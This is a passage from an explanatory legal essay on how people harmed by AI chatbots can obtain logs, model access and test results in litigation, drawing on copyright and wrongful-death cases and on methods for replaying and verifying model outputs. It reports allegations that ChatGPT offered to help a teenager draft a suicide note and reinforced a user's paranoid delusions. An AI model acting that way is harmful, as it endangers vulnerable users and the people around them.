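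A New Jersey appeals court rejected that reasoning in *State v. Pickett* (2021) because a description of the method could not show whether the code carried it out correctly, and the published evidence was not independent. TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies, and the version used in the case was newer than every study the prosecution cited. The company had offered an inspection on condition that the expert take only handwritten notes, under video surveillance, with an automatic $1 million penalty. The court found that these terms made meaningful review impossible and ordered disclosure under a protective order.

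The defence in *Pickett* could also point to the hidden flaw in FST, the rival DNA program described earlier. The two other courts that ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code also heard arguments about errors in comparable software. This is encouraging for later claimants, but the FST flaw could be cited only after someone had won access to that program's code.

Criminal cases are only an analogy for civil liability. A criminal defendant has constitutional rights that a person suing for money does not, which might make a judge more willing to order disclosure. But civil parties can generally demand far more from each other before trial than a criminal defendant can. The TrueAllele disputes were also about whether the prosecution's evidence was reliable, while the woman in the lithium case wants to prove that a product hurt her. The criminal cases are still relevant because they show how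 readily judges accept a developer's account of its own software.

The circular problem is real, but claimants' lawyers are sometimes to blame for a missing record. In a January 14, 2026 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described evidence that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel for the past seven months". Workday had given them a list of its customers in October 2025, but they had not sent any subpoenas. They apparently did not download some of the documents Workday produced until months later. They also never filed the additional arguments Beeler had requested on the bias-testing data.

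### Why developers resist

Companies have good reasons to resist some requests. Their lawyers may have to read every document before handing it over, and a request for "everything about medical safety" could cover millions of messages, most of them irrelevant to lithium. Judges call such a request a fishing expedition. In her March order, Elkins quoted an earlier ruling that a party must make "some threshold showing of relevance" before it can obtain its opponent's files. Without that requirement, someone with a weak claim could use the cost of discovery to force a settlement.

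But the party trying to avoid that cost is usually the one estimating it. Cen and colleagues describe litigation over MiDAS, a Michigan system that automatically accused people of unemployment fraud. The state agency estimated that it would cost $1.5 million just to check contractors' emails for privileged material. It also proposed to produce claimants' records by opening them screen by screen, printing each page and scanning the printouts. The defendants' lawyers, who also wanted the records, replied that a single database query could export the same data. The judge did not settle the technical question without hearing from IT staff on both sides, but made clear that the agency could not start from the most burdensome method. The court ordered production despite the cost estimates.

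Privacy is a more serious objection. A search for other lithium errors would turn up conversations with people who have bipolar disorder and never agreed to let a stranger's lawyers read what they wrote. Removing names helps, but someone's job, town and medical history may still identify them. Courts have already weighed such concerns in copyright disputes over ChatGPT logs.

Developers have the strongest case for protecting their weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards. A court can punish the person who leaked them but cannot get them back. A law firm or university laboratory probably also has weaker security than the developer. An injured person can usually prove more with logs and supervised testing than with the weights themselves, and neither requires the weights to leave the company.

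### Weighing benefit against risk

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test to help judges decide such disputes more consistently.

The judge first asks whether the claimant needs more evidence than she already has to prove her case, and whether full access to the company's evidence would let her prove it. The test continues only if both answers are yes, because otherwise either she does not need the access or it would not help her.

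Next, the judge works out the least access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the basic facts of her claim. The judge divides this baseline's benefit to the plaintiff by its risk to the company, then does the same for the access the plaintiff requested. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high as the baseline's.

In the lithium case, the baseline might be to let her expert query the old version of the model with the app's system prompt. The figures below are invented.

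| Access | Benefit to her | Risk to the company | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the old model (baseline) | $200,000 | $50,000 | 4 | Sets the standard |
| A sample of logs about lithium | $500,000 | $100,000 | 5 | Passes |
| The full weights | $600,000 | $10 million | 0.06 | Fails |

In the final step, the company can offer a substitute for the log sample, such as anonymised results from its own search of the logs. The judge accepts the offer only if it would let her prove the same thing and would not lower the ratio. A company that values secrecy above all could even accept an adverse inference, which lets the jury assume that the withheld evidence would have hurt the company's case.

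The results look sensible, but they depend heavily on who supplies the numbers. The $10 million risk could represent a 1 per cent chance of losing a model worth $1 billion. If the expert worked in a secure room and the chance of a leak fell to 1 in 10,000, the risk would be $100,000, the ratio would be 6, and the weights would pass. The developer knows the most about the model's value and the chance of a leak, but it also has a strong incentive to exaggerate them, so a judge would probably need an independent security expert to check its estimates.

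Benefit is even harder to estimate. The figures in the table represent how much each kind of access would help the woman's case, which nobody can know before seeing the records. Cen and colleagues recognise this and instead define benefit as what she would have to spend to recreate the access herself. But a large model is extremely expensive to recreate. If training a similar one cost $100 million, the ratio for the weights would be 10 even at the original $10 million risk, and a request for them would easily pass. Cen and colleagues expect such requests to fail, so their definition seems to give the opposite result from the one they intend.

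Comparing ratios also has an odd side effect. If the developer made its query system safer and cut the baseline risk from $50,000 to $20,000, the baseline ratio would rise to 10. The log sample would then fail, even though its own benefit and risk had not changed.

Judges could get most of the benefit without doing the arithmetic. In the lithium case, a judge could ask what the weights would add to the logs and the old model. They would probably add very little, since no expert can yet reliably explain a wrong dose by examining a model's weights.

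## Who has obtained chatbot logs in court?

The best-known dispute over chatbot logs is a copyright case. In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated them to users. Other news publishers and a group of book authors brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan handles all the cases together.

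These plaintiffs can afford a long lawsuit. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the Times alone has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies. Few injury claims are worth that much. But much like the woman with lithium poisoning, the newspapers started out with examples of bad output, while OpenAI had the records that would show how common it was.

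### The New York Times and OpenAI

The Times made its first requests in February 2024, asking, among other things, which of its articles were in the training data. OpenAI offered to let the plaintiffs inspect the data, and said at a hearing that September that it did "not currently have tools" to search it efficiently. The court then ordered what the parties called a sandbox, a tightly controlled set-up in a single room in San Francisco, where the plaintiffs could run searches on laptops that OpenAI supplied.

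By November 2024, OpenAI had also provided two virtual machines, which are computers simulated on a larger server. On November 14, its engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of them. The newspapers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours on searches that month. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original file names and folders, so the newspapers could not use it to determine where their articles had been used. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

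The parties then fought over whether OpenAI had to preserve its logs. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it, and the newspapers feared that evidence of copying was disappearing. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the plaintiffs wanted the court to "override the decisions of OpenAI's users", according to Law360's *OpenAI*. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, after the two sides reached an agreement, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved.

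Meanwhile the newspapers asked for copies of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. The newspapers accepted, but OpenAI then tried to hand over only the conversations in the sample that contained search terms related to the plaintiffs' works. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026), Wang thought even conversations with no copied text could be relevant to fair use, the defence that the law permits this kind of copying. To assess that defence, a court may want to know what people mostly use ChatGPT for.

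OpenAI appealed to Stein and lost on January 5, 2026. It relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which an appeals court set aside an order to disclose wiretapped phone calls. Stein distinguished that case because the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI. He found that users' privacy was adequately protected because the sample was a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI stores, the company would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see what remained.

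The sample covered only December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded deleted chats, temporary chats and business customers' chats, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025). In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as "recently discovered". Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. Logs from after the filter might show very little copying even if ChatGPT had copied a lot earlier. The same problem would arise in the lithium case if the app company blocked dosing questions after the woman's accident, because only older logs would show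 how often the app had answered them incorrectly.

### What could OpenAI search?

In the same ruling, Wang found that OpenAI had sent a badly prepared witness to answer questions about its data. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright suits, quotes her finding that his answers and his lawyers' objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination" of the company. The plaintiffs questioned him again in April 2026, six weeks after the main period for gathering evidence ended.

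In July the publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI. They say the second round of questioning revealed that OpenAI had been able to search its training data and logs all along, and had already looked for their articles. In May 2025 the same witness had declared in writing that OpenAI could not search a large set of logs for specific content and would have to build a tool to do so. The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations, or compressing them so that nobody could search them, and of continuing to delete some after the preservation order. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to tell the jury that the full logs would have shown substantial copying.

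That is one side's account, and the public version of the filing blacks out much of the testimony behind it. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March.

The dispute shows how hard it is to check a company's claim that it cannot search its own records, whoever is right about the deletions. News Plaintiffs count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences before they filed this one. The woman's lawyer could not afford to do that. She could start more cheaply by asking the developer early on to state under oath which searches of its logs it has run for its own purposes. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for its own safety review, and a company that can do that would struggle to argue that it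 cannot look for the word "lithium".

### Users, heirs and victims

In an injury case, the claimant usually first needs one person's conversations with the chatbot. How many of them she already has when she sues depends mostly on whose account was used.

| Claimant | What she may already have | What may stand in her way |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Screenshots, her chat history, or a download of her data if the service offers one | She may have deleted chats, and a download may leave out hidden instructions and safety flags |
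| The user's heir | Whatever is on the dead person's phone or computer | A locked device, or a company that refuses to release the account |
| Someone the user harmed | Only what the user, the police or journalists have made public | The user's privacy, and perhaps a federal law on stored messages |

Matthew and Maria Raine, the first parents to sue OpenAI over a child's suicide, are heirs who already had the chats when they sued. After their 16-year-old son Adam died in April 2025, they found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and printed more than 3,000 pages, so they could quote them at length in the complaint they filed that August. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the complaint describes several conversations about suicide and alleges that ChatGPT offered to help Adam write a suicide note.

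In November 2025 OpenAI answered that the family had picked out passages from Adam's chats that needed more context. It filed the full transcripts under seal and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury could take those messages as evidence that the safeguards worked, or that the system detected that a teenager was suicidal and continued the conversation.

The estate of Suzanne Adams had far fewer chat logs. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's paranoid delusions and directed them at her. The estate could quote some of the chats because Soelberg had posted videos of them online, but it alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the complete logs, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued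 for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). The missing conversations could include those from his last days, which matter most for causation.

The estate says OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement as its reason for refusing, Dataconomy reports. In its public statement, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking but did not explain the refusal. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since handed over the rest.

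About two weeks earlier, OpenAI had told the court in the Raine case that the full chat history was essential. That doesn't strictly contradict its refusal to give the Adams estate the logs, though the two positions look inconsistent and I think the contrast is unflattering. The Raines had already put their son's chats before a court, whereas the Adams estate was complaining about a refusal that came before its lawsuit. Once it had sued, the estate could formally demand the logs and ask a judge to enforce the demand.

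Soelberg's own estate is also suing. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the estate's case go ahead alongside the mother's, because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve its claims. Soelberg's estate has a better argument than his mother's for getting the chats without a court order. Under OpenAI's terms, users own what they type and what ChatGPT answers, so Soelberg's heirs can argue that they now own the conversations. His mother had no such account for her heirs to inherit, so her estate has to rely on discovery or on the cooperation of Soelberg's heirs, whose interests may differ from its own.

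Claimants who demand chat logs can expect the company to demand evidence from them too. In the Raine case, OpenAI asked for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial, and for any photographs and eulogies. In the copyright case, it asked for the prompts the Times had used to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The companies in the lithium case could similarly ask how many times the woman's expert entered her question before the app gave another dangerous answer.

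But they might not get everything she typed into a chatbot. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes a New York state case in which Justice Rhonda Fischer blocked a subpoena for a person's ChatGPT records because they were legal research and preparation for a lawsuit. If the woman later asked ChatGPT whether she could sue, she could make the same argument about that conversation. The argument would not protect her original question about lithium, which she asked as a patient.

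### The Tumbler Ridge chats

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in federal court in California. OpenAI has said that it banned her account in June 2025 but that she opened another. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police to the first account.

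OpenAI and Altman tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT under seal. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that they had not shown specific, compelling reasons for sealing them. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already revealed many of the conversations. She set their release for December 8, with narrow redactions. Passages on making explosives and other weapons will be withheld from the public, and the two sides must propose a way to file them under seal. The plaintiffs also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but Corley refused because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor are a central issue in the case. As of December 5, The Canadian Press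 had reported no appeal.

In this ruling, Corley decided whether the public could read chats that were already in the court's files. The ruling did not order OpenAI to give the families any evidence, which is a decision governed by different rules. To get a record from an opponent, a claimant has to show that it is relevant and worth the burden of producing it, and a protective order can then keep it from everyone outside the case. But when a party files the record in support of an important motion, federal courts in California presume that the public may see it, and the party that wants secrecy has to justify keeping it sealed. The ruling therefore helps a claimant who hasn't yet seen the chats only indirectly.

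OpenAI has argued that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, covers ChatGPT. The Act generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing their contents. It has exceptions, such as when the user consents or the police have a warrant, but courts have found no exception for ordinary civil subpoenas. If the Act does cover ChatGPT, the victim of a violent user might be unable to get that user's chats from OpenAI unless the user or the user's heirs consent.

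Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not rule that it never applies, and other judges do not have to follow her. Still, I think her result is probably right. An email provider passes a message on to someone else, but a person who writes to ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's own system. OpenAI is therefore arguably the recipient, and the Act lets a recipient consent to disclosure.

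The Act would be less of an obstacle for heirs. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the administrators of a dead man's estate could consent to the release of his emails. By that reasoning, Soelberg's estate could consent to the release of his chats, but his mother's estate could not. The woman with lithium poisoning could consent herself.

### Evidence of what the company knew

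The chats alone cannot prove what OpenAI's staff knew. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the families will want to know who reviewed the first account, what that person thought of it, and why nobody called the police. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to provide documents about the shooting. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is challenging the order in court, so even a regulator with an open investigation may have to wait for the documents.

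The coordinated California cases over ChatGPT should eventually produce rulings on safety tests and release decisions, because the families allege that OpenAI designed and released a dangerous product. As of early December 2026, no such ruling had been widely reported. The copyright case offers only partial guidance. In March, Wang granted the plaintiffs portions of a private journal kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which had come to light in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Launch approvals are less personal than a private journal, so they should be easier to obtain.

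Test results may be harder to obtain than logs. According to News Plaintiffs, the court denied their request for evaluations OpenAI ran after the lawsuits began, but left them free to ask again. A similar ruling would hinder the plaintiff less in an injury case, because the most useful tests there are the ones run before the accident.

Injured families may also benefit from other people's lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, 2026. Those states have more money and staff than a family. The woman could use any internal records they obtain only if a judge made the records public or allowed the states to share them, but knowing that a particular test report exists would make it easier for her to request it.

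### Other people's conversations

Most of the people whose chats went to the newspapers' lawyers have nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order. The comparison is partly persuasive, since people tell ChatGPT things they might not put in an email. Stein's point that they did so voluntarily is a weak answer, because someone who chooses to share a question about her medication with the company that runs a chatbot has not chosen to share it with a newspaper's lawyers.

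Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) reports that safeguards allowed only the plaintiffs' lawyers and expert analysts to see the conversations. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, said he could not imagine the lawyers trying to identify anyone. He added that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Bloomberg Law that he "absolutely" expects similar requests for chatbot logs in suits over psychological harm.

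An injured person rarely needs 20 million conversations, and a random sample could be nearly useless to her. If one conversation in a million were about a missed dose of lithium, a sample of that size would contain only about 20. A search for lithium questions would find far more of them while exposing far fewer people's conversations. OpenAI's proposal to use search terms failed in the copyright case partly because conversations unrelated to the news were also relevant. In the lithium case, conversations about other subjects are irrelevant, but the search would have to return every answer about lithium doses, including the safe ones, so that someone could work out how often the app made the mistake.

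The conversations that such a search found would be more sensitive, however, and removing names might not hide who wrote them. Removing more detail could better protect the writers, but it can also ruin the evidence. News Plaintiffs complain that OpenAI blacked out so much of the 20 million conversations that they were "unusable". Software that removed every number from the lithium conversations would also remove the doses. A pharmacist bound by the protective order could check the redactions on a few hundred conversations by hand, which nobody could do for 20 million.

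## Can a model be examined without exposing secrets?

The woman with lithium poisoning can have her expert run tests and searches on the developer's machines, so she does not need her own copy of the model. Courts can arrange this in several ways, which differ in what the company keeps secret and who does the work.

| Arrangement | What stays hidden | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on the developer's machines | Everything except the expert's notes and a few short extracts | Her expert, in a room and on a computer that the developer provides |
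| Experts-only access | The material itself, from her and from the public | Her lawyers and experts |
| Neutral expert chosen by the judge | The raw material, possibly even from her lawyers | The neutral expert, whose fee the judge divides between the parties |
| Special master | Whatever the master finds irrelevant or privileged | The master, often a retired judge, at the parties' expense |
| De-identified sample | Users' names, and every conversation outside the sample | The developer removes the names, and her expert analyses the rest |
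| Text search of training data | All text that does not match the search | Her expert, or the developer on her behalf |

### Secure rooms and neutral experts

In the New York Times litigation, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only in a room with no internet connection, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) sets similar rules for data that Microsoft held from the later stages of training OpenAI's models. The plaintiffs' experts give five days' notice and then work on a secured laptop in a room that Microsoft chooses. They can search the data and write down statistics, but they cannot copy text into their notes. Microsoft may watch them from outside the room, but only to prevent copying. If they need an extract for a court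 filing, they save it in a special folder, and Microsoft has seven business days to produce it or object.

These terms are much fairer than the ones TrueAllele's maker offered, which required handwritten notes and carried an automatic $1 million penalty. They still put most of the burden on the claimant, who pays an expert to travel to the room and work there. The expert also needs Microsoft's approval to install any extra software, and an earlier *Stipulation and Order* (2024) gave OpenAI the same power over its own data. Even if the company approves every request, it learns from them what the expert plans to look for.

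Experts-only access can keep plaintiffs from seeing the evidence in their own cases. The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) in the book authors' suits against OpenAI is typical. It has a basic "confidential" tier and two stricter ones, one for source code and an "attorneys' eyes only" tier for other extremely sensitive material. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell, who had spent months talking to its chatbots. Her lawyers read the last messages he wrote and cited them in court before the company agreed to settle in January 2026. But in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a US Senate subcommittee that she could not read the messages herself because the company claimed them as trade secrets, though they seem unlikely to be useful to a competitor.

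A judge can reject such a broad claim. In music publishers' copyright suit against Anthropic over song lyrics, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put users' conversations in the ordinary "confidential" tier. Its *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) kept only Anthropic's training datasets and most detailed usage figures in the strictest tier. If the developer tried to stop the woman from reading her own conversation, her lawyer could cite that order.

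If the developer does not trust the woman's expert, the judge can appoint a neutral one under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, and both sides can question that expert under oath. Judges seldom do this. A neutral expert would save the woman some money, but a jury would probably give that expert's opinion great weight, and she would struggle to expose a mistake in it if her own expert had not seen the same material. A special master instead helps the judge manage the case and could, for example, read disputed emails in private and recommend which ones the woman should get.

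### Samples and searches

In the song lyrics case, Magistrate Judge Susan Van Keulen (2025) ordered Anthropic to produce a statistically significant sample of conversations with its Claude models. She also barred the company from arguing later that the sample was unrepresentative.

The two sides then disagreed about the size. They accepted that about 6 records in 100,000 would be relevant, and that the estimate should have 95 per cent confidence. The number of records needed is then roughly

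*n* = 1.96² / (*p* × *r*²)

where *p* is the expected share of relevant records (0.00006) and *r* is the margin of error as a fraction of that share. The publishers wanted a 5 per cent margin, which by their calculation in the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025) took 24.5 million records. Anthropic offered 1 million, for a margin of 25 per cent. After questioning both sides' experts, Van Keulen settled on 5 million, for a margin of about 11.3 per cent. A sample of that size should contain about 300 relevant records, give or take 34.

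She relied on the confidentiality rules and did not make Anthropic remove personal details from each conversation, which she thought would be "impractical if not impossible". A company can protect users better by handing over only counts. OpenAI's draft *Proposed Order re: Conversation Data Sampling* (2025) was meant to test whether the chats users deleted differed from the ones they kept. OpenAI would draw two samples of 5 million records, search them for terms such as the newspapers' names and "paywall", and give the newspapers only the number of matches. No outsider would read any conversations, but the newspapers would have to trust OpenAI's search. Counts would also help little in the lithium case, because the number of conversations that mention lithium does not show how many gave the wrong dose.

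Training data is harder to search because there is so much of it. *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (Rao and Crudo, 2025) notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a suit against OpenAI, authors gave up on a search for just one of their books because it would have taken more than six hours.

Rao and Crudo suggest that a developer could instead provide an index of hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. An author could calculate the hash of her book and look for it in the index without seeing anyone else's work. The method finds only exact copies, so an edition with one extra comma would not match. It would not help the woman's expert, who does not know which wrong passage to look for and would have to search for "lithium" and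 read the results.

### Replaying the conversation

Replay measures how often the model makes the disputed mistake:

1. Load the model version named in the log, along with any safety classifiers that were running.
2. Restore the app company's system prompt as it stood that day.
3. Enter the conversation up to the woman's question, including any earlier messages the app sent along.
4. Use the same settings, especially the one for randomness.
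5. Decide what counts as a dangerous answer before seeing any results.
6. Generate the answer many times, starting afresh each time, and count the dangerous ones.

The expert cannot expect the model to repeat its original answer word for word. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers, because the server's calculations varied slightly with the number of requests it was handling at once.

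Suppose the expert runs the conversation 1,000 times and sees no dangerous answer. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent, so the expert can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

With 1,000 runs, the expert would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing an answer that occurs once in 10,000 runs, because 0.9999^1000 is about 0.905. The expert would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the app answered a million such questions a year, that answer would reach about 100 people.

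Suppose that 12 of the 1,000 answers are dangerous. The measured rate is 1.2 per cent, and the true rate is probably between 0.6 and 2.1 per cent. This is good evidence of a defect, because it shows that the woman's schedule was not a one-off. The expert could then add an instruction to send all lithium questions to a pharmacist and run the test again. If the dangerous answers disappeared, that would also be evidence of a reasonable alternative design. The rate applies only to the woman's conversation, though, so the expert should also test other ways of asking the question.

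A measured rate proves much less about her own injury. Without the log or her screenshots, a rate of 1.2 per cent could not show that she received a dangerous answer, since nearly 99 in 100 people who asked the same question would have received a safe one. The rate also could not show that she followed the schedule, or that the schedule rather than the ibuprofen poisoned her. And 1,000 runs with no dangerous answer would not disprove what her screenshots show.

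Her expert should report every run, including the safe ones. In May 2025, Van Keulen refused to make the music publishers reveal test prompts they had not relied on, because those prompts were part of their lawyers' preparation for the case. But she left Anthropic free to ask again for specific facts. The *Joint Discovery Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) quotes a later finding that Anthropic was entitled to evidence of how often its safeguards "did not fail", because the publishers planned to use their own tests to show how often the safeguards had failed.

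### Has anyone changed the log?

A replay can't be more accurate than the log it starts from, and the companies control the log. Engineers can make later changes to the log visible by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it, as in this invented example. Real hashes are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14, user asks how to catch up on missed lithium | none | 7c1e |
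| 2 | 09:14, app answers "two tablets, twice a day" | 7c1e | a93f |
| 3 | 09:16, user asks whether to take them with food | a93f | d206 |

If someone at the company later changes "two tablets" to "one tablet", the hash of entry 2 changes, perhaps to 51b8. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, a93f, so the two entries no longer match. The company could recalculate entry 3 as well, but the final hash would then no longer be d206. To catch this, someone outside the company must already have a copy of d206. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed chaining records this way in 1991, and their company later printed hashes in the New York Times's classified advertisements, where nobody could alter them. A hash does not reveal the conversation, so a developer could deposit one with an outside service every hour without giving away a secret.

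The chain cannot reveal an event that never entered the log, such as a warning from a classifier that nobody had connected to the log. It also cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. If the software recorded "one tablet" while showing the woman "two tablets", the chain would preserve the false record, and her screenshots would be the only evidence against it. An app could reduce both problems by giving each user a receipt with the hash of every answer as it appeared on the screen. The user could then prove that an entry was missing or wrong.

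### Proving which model ran

The woman's expert also needs to know that the developer has loaded the right model. If the developer deposited a hash of the weights at each release, a neutral expert could calculate the hash of the saved version and compare the two. This works for even the largest models, because calculating a hash is far easier than running the model. A match would prove that the file has not changed since the deposit, but not that it produced the woman's answer.

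A stronger method from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. But frontier models are much larger, and a popular app may have to answer thousands of questions in that time.

Hardware attestation is the more practical option for frontier models. A chip signs a statement of which software the machine has loaded, and outsiders check the signature. Google has used the technique since November 2025 in Private AI Compute, a service that runs its Gemini models in the cloud while keeping users' data private. Such services tend to discard conversations after answering, so a court would still need a separate log. In October 2025, researchers also published an attack called TEE.fail,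 which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the secret keys that produce the signatures, which would let an attacker forge them. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer with its own data centre has.

Proving what data trained a model is harder still. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed that a developer save copies of the model throughout training so that a checker could repeat short stretches and compare the results. Other researchers soon found ways to forge such records. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues published a zero-knowledge proof of training, but it took about 15 minutes per training step for a model with only 10 million parameters. Frontier developers do not appear to offer either kind of proof. They could still deposit hashes of their training files, which would at least show whether the files they produce in court have changed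 since the deposit.

### Will a court accept the results?

In federal court, Rule 702 allows an expert to testify only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and reliably applies reliable methods to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges also consider whether the method can be tested, how often it errs, and whether other experts have reviewed and accepted it. California's state courts, where many of the ChatGPT cases are, apply their own standards.

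A replay should do well under Rule 702, because its error rate is easy to calculate and the developer's expert can repeat it. An explanation based on the model's internal activity would have trouble meeting the rule, since competent researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same network. The song lyrics case suggests that judges can handle the statistics. Van Keulen got the two experts to agree on a range of acceptable margins before she chose one. She also struck a paragraph from the Anthropic expert's declaration, because Claude had supplied a false title and authors for a source while formatting the citation.

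Federal judges have spent three years considering whether AI evidence needs its own rule. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to AI output offered without a supporting expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the proposal. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, but its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, set out a revised draft for further study in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials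 as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

The delay should not hurt the woman much. Her expert would testify about the replay, so Rule 702 would apply anyway. The new rule is also not about evidence like the dangerous schedule, which she would offer to show that it was wrong and hurt her, not as an expert opinion that the jury should believe. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes a rival proposal by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who would treat AI statements as hearsay. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people told them, but it covers only statements that a party offers as true, so the same distinction should protect her.

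Rule 707 could matter if the developer used a second model to grade a million logged answers and had an employee with no expertise present the count. Under the revised draft, the developer would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced that count. Under the draft's explanatory note, the judge would consider whether anyone can reproduce the result, whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether the other side has access to it. A developer that wanted to rely on the count would therefore have a reason to let the woman's expert examine the system.

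That expert may be hard to find. Cen and colleagues warn that independent experts are increasingly scarce because AI companies employ so many people with the necessary skills. A judge looking for a neutral expert would have to choose from the same small group. Replay reduces the problem because it mainly requires a programmer, a statistician and a pharmacist, none of whom needs to have worked for an AI company.

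## What follows when records are missing?

A replay requires a log, and the app company may tell the woman with lithium poisoning that it does not have one. Her options then depend on why the log is missing.

| How the log came to be missing | Did the company breach a duty to preserve evidence? | What she can argue |
|---|---|---|
| The software never recorded the conversation | No | A careful company would have recorded conversations about drug doses |
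| A routine policy deleted it before anyone could foresee a claim | No | A careful company would have kept it for longer |
| The company deleted it, or let the policy delete it, after a claim was foreseeable | Yes, unless it took reasonable steps to keep it | The court should repair the damage to her case, and perhaps punish the company |

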